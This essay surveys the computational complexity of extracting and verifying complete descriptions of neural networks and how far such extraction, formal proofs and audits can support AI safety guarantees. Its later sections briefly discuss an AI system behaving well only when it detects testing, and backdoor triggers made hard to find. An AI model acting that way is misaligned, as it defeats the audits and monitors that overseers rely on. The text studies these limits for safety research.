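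A claim that some neuron in an image classifier detects noses can't be checked directly against the neuron's exact formula, because that formula would be about pixels. The same problem arises for many safety requirements, which involve concepts, such as deception, that have no input symbol. Someone has to propose a reading of the hidden states, and the evidence for it can be only as strong as the restrictions on the map from states to concepts and the variety of the tests allow.

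## How large a complete description is and what it costs to find

A network with binary inputs and outputs always has a complete description, but that description may be very long, slow to compute, or slow to use for answering questions. A description can have some of these problems without the others. A truth table is long and slow to fill in, but looking up one row is quick. The network's weights are also a complete description, and anyone who has the network already has them, but it can be very hard to tell from the weights whether any input turns the output on.

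### One function in six languages

Suppose a network takes a majority vote over 21 inputs, so its output is on when at least 11 of them are on. The size of a complete description depends on the language:

| Language | Size |
|---|---|
| M-of-N rules | 1 rule |
| Threshold neuron | 21 weights and a threshold |
| Decision diagram | 121 questions |
| If-then rules joined by "or" | 352,716 rules with 11 conditions each |
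| Decision tree | 705,431 questions |
| Truth table | 2,097,152 rows |

If-then rules for a majority vote over 21 inputs need a separate conjunction for every choice of 11 inputs. A decision tree tests one input at a time until 11 are on or 11 are off. A decision diagram does the same, but its branches rejoin when they have the same number of inputs on and the same number off. It therefore needs only one test for each pair of counts. Each count runs from 0 to 10, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 tests.

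No description language is best for every function. Alexander and Mozer pointed out in 1994 that simple M-of-N rules can't capture some symbolic behaviour, such as "exactly one of a and b". In one small network for this function, a hidden neuron h is on when both inputs are on, and the output is on when a + b − 2h is at least 1. An M-of-N rule would count how many of the conditions "a is on", "b is on" and "h is off" hold. The count is two both when only a is on and when both inputs are on, but the output is on only in the first case. Parity over 21 inputs needs over a million if-then rules, while a decision diagram for the same function needs 41 questions.

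For networks with real-valued inputs and outputs, a complete description can be infinite in one language and one line long in another. Wurm proves that a finite set of interval, half-space or M-of-N rules can exactly determine a ReLU network's function only if that function is constant. Each rule limits the output to a set of values that doesn't depend on the exact input, so wherever the output varies, the function can change slightly without breaking any rule. No finite set of these rules describes the hat function, but the formula (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x) describes it exactly for inputs from 0 to 1. The theorem doesn't prevent finite rule sets from describing a classifier's labels, since a label is constant throughout a region.

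### Why the costs can't all be low

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show that a computer can turn any propositional formula into an equivalent ReLU network in polynomial time. The running time therefore grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length, the usual criterion for a feasible computation. The network outputs 1 for some input exactly when some assignment of truth values makes the formula true.

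Deciding whether a formula has a model is the best-known NP-complete problem. NP is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method solves them, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

If P ≠ NP, there is no language in which a computer can always find a complete description of a network in polynomial time and also tell from the description, in polynomial time, whether the output ever comes on. With such a language, one could solve the NP-complete problem in polynomial time by turning the formula into a network, finding the network's description and checking the description to see whether the output ever comes on.

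The same argument applies to finding the shortest set of if-then rules. If no assignment of values makes a formula true, the output of its network never turns on, and the shortest set of rules for "on" is empty. If a method always found the shortest set quickly, we could therefore use it to quickly determine whether any assignment makes a formula true. Researchers have studied such limits since at least 1996, when Golea published *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*.

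Checking an extracted rule is also hard. Wurm proves that deciding whether a rule holds for every input to a given network is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if a computer can quickly verify a "no" answer when given suitable evidence, which here is a counterexample. A counterexample with real-valued inputs could have endless decimals, so the evidence can instead record which ReLUs are active and which of the rule's conditions hold. This leaves a system of linear conditions, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

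### Questions about a single decision

Users often want to know only why a model made one particular decision. Barceló and colleagues compare how hard it is to answer four such questions for three kinds of model with binary inputs. In the table, x is an input and P means that polynomial time is enough:

| Question | Decision diagram | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k values of x change the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
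| Do these particular values of x fix the output, whatever the others are? | P | P | co-NP-complete |
| Does some set of at most k values of x fix the output? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these values does the model accept? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ, the class one level above NP, contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could answer any NP question in a single step. #P contains the problems that ask how many solutions exist, and researchers widely believe its hardest problems are harder than those in Σ₂ᵖ.

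If 13 inputs to the majority neuron are on, changing three of them turns the output off, and any 11 of the 13 are enough to fix the output. If nine inputs are on and the other 12 are free, the neuron turns on for 4,083 of the 4,096 settings of the free inputs. For a neuron with unequal weights, one can work out what changes or fixes the output by ranking the inputs by how strongly they support it. Counting the settings that turn the neuron on is harder because many combinations of weights may come close to the threshold, but it is quick when the weights are small whole numbers.

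Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given question if the question is easier to answer for that class. By this standard, diagrams and single neurons are more interpretable than multilayer networks for most of the questions, but neither diagrams nor single neurons are always more interpretable than the other. They also show, using a finer scale of difficulty and some unproven but standard assumptions, that networks with six layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 layers for the question about the smallest change. They don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and it doesn't measure whether a person would understand the answers.

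The questions don't necessarily become easier when restricted to realistic inputs. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) consider the case where a second model classifies inputs as realistic or not. If that model is a multilayer network, the question about the smallest change is NP-complete even when the original classifier is a single neuron, because answering it requires searching for an input that the second model classifies as realistic.

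### Finding the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) argue in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that an artificial network's mechanisms can be hard to find even though every weight and activation is open to inspection. They call a group of neurons a sufficient circuit for an input if deleting all the other neurons leaves the network's output for that input unchanged. They ask whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for a given input.

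Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of a given size is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. One proof starts from the problem of finding k nodes in a graph that are all joined to each other. It turns the graph into a network with an input neuron, a neuron for each node, a neuron for each edge and an output neuron. The thresholds are set so that an edge neuron comes on only if the neurons for both its nodes are on, and the output comes on only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are on. The network then has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons (eight when k = 3) exactly when the graph contains such a group of nodes.

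Finding a circuit close to the smallest size is also hard. If a fast method never returned more than d superfluous neurons, one could apply it to d + 1 suitably joined copies of a network. At least one copy would then contain no superfluous neurons, which would give a smallest circuit. If P ≠ NP, there is also no family of fast methods that gets arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms. These results don't rule out a fast method that guarantees a circuit at most, say, twice as large as necessary.

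Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extend the analysis to many related tasks. These are some of their results for given inputs:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Decide whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a set H | co-NP-complete, but manageable if H is small |
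| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | P |
| Find at least k neurons that reach a threshold on every input in one set and on none in another | P |

Finding a circuit of at most u neurons that matches the network on every possible input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Most of the hard tasks remain hard for shallow networks.

Finding a sufficient circuit and one essential neuron in it is easy, because one can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes and then restore the last one. The restored neuron is essential, but any number of the others may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automatic method, which goes through components one at a time and removes each one whose removal has little effect, solves this easier problem. That would explain why its circuits can be larger than necessary and fail on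 new inputs.

In these results, approximation applies only to the circuit's size, and its output must still match the network's exactly. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that future work could also allow some error in the output, which might make the search easier.

### Whether trained networks are hard cases

The proofs use networks built to encode a formula or a graph. Trained networks may have a more convenient structure, and NP-complete problems aren't always hard in practice. As Adolfi and colleagues note, researchers can translate the search for a circuit on a given input into a propositional formula and give it to existing solvers, which often work reasonably well. This method does not extend to circuits that must match the network on every input.

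Exact verification is also easier for small changes to one input than for the whole input space. A network with 100 hidden ReLUs can have about 10³⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons, each of which is easy to check individually. If the property concerns only small changes to one image, most neurons can't switch between active and inactive. If only 15 out of 10,000 neurons can switch, a solver has to consider at most 32,768 patterns. A complete description has to cover every region of the input space, so successful verification for small changes to one image is weak evidence that complete extraction is feasible.

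Even checking individual properties remains difficult for large networks. Belle and colleagues report that existing verification methods do not scale to very deep networks, which are common in practice. Still, at the same seminar, Julien Girard-Satabin described seven years of applying verification tools from the French Atomic Energy Commission in industrial projects.

Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks lack structure that would make circuits easy to find, because heuristic searches often return conflicting or unfaithful circuits. This evidence is indirect, since a poor heuristic can fail on an easy problem, and searches can also disagree because a network contains many circuits that do the same thing, as Méloux and colleagues found for XOR.

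Researchers can also choose a structure in advance that makes the network easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* did this by removing most connections during training. Another option is a neural additive model, which passes each input through its own small network and adds up the outputs. With binary inputs, each small network can produce only two values, so the whole model is equivalent to a single threshold neuron. This makes it easy to find the smallest set of input values that fixes the output. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers explanations with proofs for this architecture. But an additive model, like a single neuron, can't compute XOR.

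### Whether an enormous formula explains anything

A formula with millions of terms can still be useful if it is written in a language that makes it easy for a computer to answer questions about the network. A decision diagram with a billion nodes is unreadable, but a computer can use it to find the smallest change to an input that changes the output, in time polynomial in the diagram's size. Building such a diagram can be worthwhile if people will ask many questions about the same network.

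A description can be long because of the network or because of the language it is written in, and the difference matters to a human reader. Few people would recognise a majority vote from 352,716 if-then rules, although a single M-of-N rule gives the same information. An enormous formula therefore shows only that the extraction method didn't find a simple description in its language, and the network may still have one.

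A short, clear description of a network can also leave important questions hard to answer. Suppose a network receives two 300-digit numbers and switches its output on only when their product is a particular 600-digit number. That sentence completely describes how the network's output depends on its inputs. But finding an input that switches the output on means factoring the 600-digit number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

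### Error bounds instead of completeness

An extractor can avoid much of the computation by giving up completeness and guaranteeing only that the description is "probably approximately correct". For example, it may give 95 per cent confidence that the description disagrees with the network on at most 1 per cent of inputs. A given set of rules meets this standard if it matches the network on all of 300 random inputs. If the rules were wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs, their chance of passing every test would be less than 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The number of tests needed does not depend on the size of the network.

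More tests are needed if the extractor chose the rules because they fitted the same sample, since one of many candidates may pass by luck. A description of 1,000 bits is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions of that length. Ruling out a lucky choice among them with the same confidence takes about 70,000 tests. The number of tests grows in proportion to the length of the description, so a short description is easier to certify as well as to read.

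A proof about the rules then carries over to the network in a weaker form. If the rules always have some property and disagree with the network on at most 1 per cent of inputs, the network has the property on at least 99 per cent of them. But if the property concerns a situation that makes up less than 1 per cent of inputs, the network could violate it every time that situation arises. Suppose a network takes a majority vote over 21 inputs but gives the wrong answer for one of the 2,097,152 possible input patterns. The majority rule has a 99.99 per cent chance of matching the network on all of 300 random tests. The guarantee covers only inputs from the same source as the sample, so it may not hold if users supply different ones.

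Sampling can also estimate what share of inputs a network accepts. About 18,000 random inputs are enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, but that precision is of little use when the true share is one in a billion. Barceló and colleagues show that, for a single neuron, a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of accepted inputs to within any chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for multilayer networks. An estimate within 50 per cent of the true number would be zero if the network accepts no inputs and positive otherwise, so it would show whether a formula encoded in the network can be satisfied.

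## What extraction would and would not do for alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, including in situations that nobody has tested. A safety requirement such as "the network never does X" covers every input, and so does an extracted description. A sound description is enough to prove such a requirement if the requirement follows from it. If a requirement in the chosen language doesn't follow, the network may still satisfy it, unless the description is also complete, in which case the network violates it.

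### Guarantees that survive learning

Schultz Kisby and colleagues hold that alignment largely means building networks with guarantees that training preserves. Their example is the puffin network's classification "penguins are birds", which survives later learning because switching on penguin activates bird, no negative connection leads to bird, and Hebb's rule never lowers a weight.

By contrast, the network loses the exception "penguins don't fly" when it learns about puffins. Many safety requirements have the same form, in that some output must stay off. The theorem on Hebbian learning implies that a builder could protect the exception by keeping the activity for penguins and puffins from ever meeting. But then the two could not share a neuron for "bird", and the network would lose a useful generalisation.

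The guarantee in their example also specifies what the network will learn. A guarantee that covers training data nobody has chosen yet needs a more general argument, like the one about negative connections. Schultz Kisby gives network verification and "the possibility of AI alignment" as his long-term goals, and the three researchers say the idea is at an early stage. Their view of alignment assumes that somebody has already written down the right constraints.

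### Replacing the network with proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose deploying code extracted from a neural network instead of the network itself. They argue that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn. A network's output changes smoothly with its weights, so training can improve it in small steps, while a search through all possible Python programs has no such guidance. Once training is over, they argue, ordinary code could run the same algorithm just as efficiently. They would therefore let a network discover the algorithm, have another AI system extract it as code, and prove that the code meets a specification written by people.

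The result would be proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof a machine can check. Secure hardware would run only this kind of software. People would not have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python.

Under this plan, a mistake in the extraction can't invalidate the safety proof, because the proof is about the code that actually runs. But an incomplete extraction makes the code less capable, since it lacks whatever the extraction missed. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, but there is little evidence for this. MIPS produced correct programs for about half of its 62 small tasks, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model is equivalent to any simple program. In the talk *Formal Verification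 is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but he says this is no substitute for work on AI safety, and that doing it instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI, based on Gödel's completeness theorem. By this theorem, any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find.

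For a fully described machine with finitely many states, the inference is correct and doesn't need Gödel. Checking every state would either find a violation or prove that there is none. But that proof might be too long for anyone to produce, so a machine can be safe without anyone being able to show it. If the axioms describe the system only in part, the inference fails, since a proof can be missing simply because the axioms leave out a relevant fact. For example, the two laws for two-input neurons don't prove that a particular neuron is off at (1,0), because some neurons that obey the laws are on there, but that particular neuron may still be off.

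### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader programme with three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either as a proof or as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

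The programme needs a world model because harm depends on an output's consequences. Even a complete description of a network's inputs and outputs can't show whether the dose of medicine it recommends will hurt a particular patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Ordinary testing is near the bottom. Automated searches for dangerous inputs rank higher, but they reach level 8 only if one can calculate how much of the system's behaviour they have not covered. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and this limit is certain to be correct according to the world model.

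Extraction is optional in this programme, because a verifier can check an AI system's outputs without anyone understanding how the system produced them. In one of the programme's examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, and the verifier has to prove that the two versions do the same thing. Extraction would be more useful where a guarantee must cover all outputs in advance, or where there is no time to check each one.

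### What a safety claim needs besides the description

Suppose that a network stops a robot arm when someone comes near, and that its complete description is "stop if the sensor reads 1 metre or less". The conclusion that the moving arm will never touch anyone needs five premises:

- The description is true of the weights that are running on the robot.
- The sensor reading really is the distance to the nearest person.
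- The requirement, "the moving arm never touches anyone", has an exact formal statement.
- A computer can check in reasonable time whether the requirement follows.
- The world model is right about how fast people move and how quickly the arm stops.

Extraction can establish the first premise, but only for the weights that the extractor examined. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the owner of a machine with a safety proof must also check that the proof describes that machine. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot check this directly. Dickson expects such proofs to require continuous physical inspections. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave the check to tamper-proof hardware, but someone would then have to verify the hardware.

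The second premise is easy to test for a distance sensor and much harder to test for the concepts that matter in a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this requires a reliable way to extract the network's beliefs, which they call difficult for black-box models. A complete description of the activations would not be enough, because almost any pattern can stand for a belief if the encoding map is arbitrary.

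Stating the requirement is often the hardest part. A specification can replace "harm" with something measurable, such as a list of forbidden topics, but a strong optimiser may comply with the list and still do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider specifications that use a trained network to recognise the difficult concepts. A proof would then show only that this network never detects harm. They argue that most approaches to AI safety have to formalise what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't specific to theirs.

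Narrow requirements are more promising. "Nobody can log in without valid credentials" is easy to state, and so is "this DNA synthesiser can't make any of these listed pathogens". Proving that the synthesiser can't make anything harmful would also require predicting how unknown sequences affect the body. Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals of this kind require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

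The general checking problem is hard even for networks that people can describe exactly. Tegmark and Omohundro count on AI to find the proofs. They cite a system that proved 82.6 per cent of MetaMath's theorems in 2022, and automated provers have improved since. A better prover can find short proofs that people would miss, but it can't help if every proof is enormous. Dickson says much of the difficulty comes earlier, in building the world model and measuring the state of the world, and he sees less sign that AI will soon help there.

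### Models that are sound but not exact

In the robot arm example, the proof depends on how fast the world model assumes people can move. Suppose the arm moves at no more than 1 metre per second and stops within 0.3 seconds. If nobody approaches faster than 2 metres per second, the gap shrinks by at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 metres before the arm stops, so the proof succeeds. If someone runs at 3 metres per second, the gap can shrink by 1.2 metres in that time and the person can get hit, even though the network and its description are the same.

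Dickson argues that proofs can therefore apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers formally verified the landing computer's software. Their proof covered faults in the code, but not a short circuit in the computer or the landing itself.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and others, accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model. It argues that the model needs to be sound but not complete, so it can leave many things unspecified. For the robot arm, the model can allow every path with a speed of up to 6 metres per second instead of predicting which path a person will take. The arm must then stop at a distance of 2.1 metres, so it stops more often than necessary. The model still needs some limit on speed, because without one no stopping distance would be enough.

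An upper bound on pedestrians' speed is a useful model of this kind, so it seems too sweeping for one commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* to call the claim that such models are feasible "risible". A question in another comment on the same reply is harder to answer: how could anyone construct a sound model of human psychology? Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours. But a set wide enough to include every way a reader might react to a chatbot's message would probably include a harmful reaction to almost any message, so the verifier would have to reject nearly all of them.

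Martinez Suñe objects that Dickson misrepresents the programme, which doesn't require a zero failure rate and whose specifications can include probabilities. This is true of Dalrymple and colleagues' version. Dickson's criticism applies better to Tegmark and Omohundro, who promise AI that can't do what is provably impossible.

Probabilistic guarantees still weaken over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If a system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, it does so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. Raising the bound to 99 per cent for the same number of steps requires an ε of about 0.00001.

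Proponents therefore suggest deploying a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. They would also add a monitor that compares the world with the model and hands control to a more cautious system when the two differ. The guarantee holds only if the model fits the world, and the monitor checks whether it does. The commenter who rejects the models supports monitoring but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee, which overlooks this condition. For the robot arm, the monitor would detect anyone moving faster than the model allows, though this would help only if the arm could still stop in time.

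*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those limits. For a robot arm or a chatbot, ignorance about people is a much bigger problem than errors in current physics.

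### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove things about it. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no feedforward network, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually determines the output.

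There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can run the network on all of them and get its exact accuracy. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues used the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For example, the network is right on the input 10, 20, 50, 30 if it is right on every input that contains 50, ends in 30 and consists only of 10, 30 and 50 or only of 20, 30 and 50. The proof therefore only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers.

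Still shorter proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers and use more of the explanation. These are the averages for some of their 102 proof strategies:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof using the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
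| The same with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |
| With further simplifications of the network | 2 million | 28.3% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the proved minimum accuracy changes. Using the structure of attention makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers that minimum by less than five percentage points. The next step shortens the proof by only a further factor of 16 and lowers the minimum by another 25 points.

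The cruder estimates lose so much because they combine worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of the network contributes −10 when the largest number is even and 0 when it is odd, while another part contributes 10 when it is even and 0 when it is odd. The sum is always 0, but adding the two minimums gives −10. The better estimate first moves everything that depends only on the largest number into one of the parts, which gives the correct minimum of 0 in this example.

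A proof has to allow for the most damage that anything left out of the explanation could do. If 100 unexplained contributions each have size 0.1 and their signs are independent and random, the total typically has size around 1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and they suggest looking for guarantees about typical cases instead.

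This work offers a way to measure degrees of understanding between "complete" and "incomplete". For proofs of equal length, the proved accuracy was higher in networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general test for explanations of how a network works. It lists Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as later work that uses the method.

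A proved minimum for average accuracy is a weak safety guarantee, though. A minimum of 95.3 per cent leaves room for errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, without identifying which ones. The method can handle other measures of performance if they can be stated formally. Gross and colleagues have demonstrated it only on this simple task, and they could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much.

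### How much an auditor has to understand

Finding faults requires much less than a complete description. Weiss and colleagues found mistakes in their email network without extracting an accurate automaton, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI predicted errors on long lists from one small circuit. Anyone can confirm these faults by running the network, even if they doubt the explanation. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues thought that help with prediction and control might be enough, and in 2026 Huang and colleagues hoped for simple programs only in parts of a language model.

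Partial understanding can also strengthen statistical evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a standard calculation from safety engineering. If two detectors each miss one dangerous input in 100 and fail independently, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if they rely on the same feature of the input, they may fail together, and the combined rate could still be one in 100. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that mechanistic interpretability might support similar calculations for the parts of a single network.

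Passing an audit with a known success rate is evidence that a model doesn't have the fault the audit tests for, although people argue against relying on audits because they can't show that no fault exists. Suppose 10 per cent of models have a certain hidden fault and an audit finds it in 80 per cent of those models. A model that passes then has only about a 2 per cent chance of having the fault. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that "Absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence" is therefore too strong for such audits.

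But the calculation depends on the success rate, which may be close to zero when a fault is designed to escape detection. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that an AI system might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested, or that someone might have planted a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. A complete description would include the trigger's effect, but finding the input that sets it off could be as hard as factoring a 600-digit number. Audits are therefore better suited to finding known kinds of fault than to ruling out deliberate concealment, and complete extraction would only partly solve this problem.

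### Why further training can void an extracted model

An extracted description is true of particular weights, and a tiny change to them can make it false. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, so its complete description is "on if a and b". If training lowers one weight by 0.01, the sum reaches only 1.99 and the neuron never turns on. With a threshold of 1.5, the description would stay true if each weight changed by up to 0.25. A proof can include such a margin, but in a large network thousands of small changes can add up to more than the margin allows.

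Developers often train a model further after studying it, and anyone with the weights of an open model can do the same. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would not run the altered version without a new proof. That would prevent unsafe use, but someone would still have to repeat the extraction and the proof after every legitimate update. A theorem about the learning rule could give a guarantee before training begins, but nobody has one for backpropagation comparable to the result for Hebbian learning.

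The proofs by Gross and colleagues are easier to renew. Each combines a calculation on one network's weights with a general argument that applies to any network with the same architecture. After further training, only the calculation needs repeating, which takes seconds at most for the shorter proofs. The new result will be correct even if the network now works differently, but the proved accuracy may then be much lower because the explanation behind the proof no longer fits the network.

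Training can also change the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a learned world model could continue training while the system is in use, to make its predictions more reliable. A proof based on the earlier version doesn't automatically hold for the new one, so the verifier would have to run again even if the AI system's weights had not changed.
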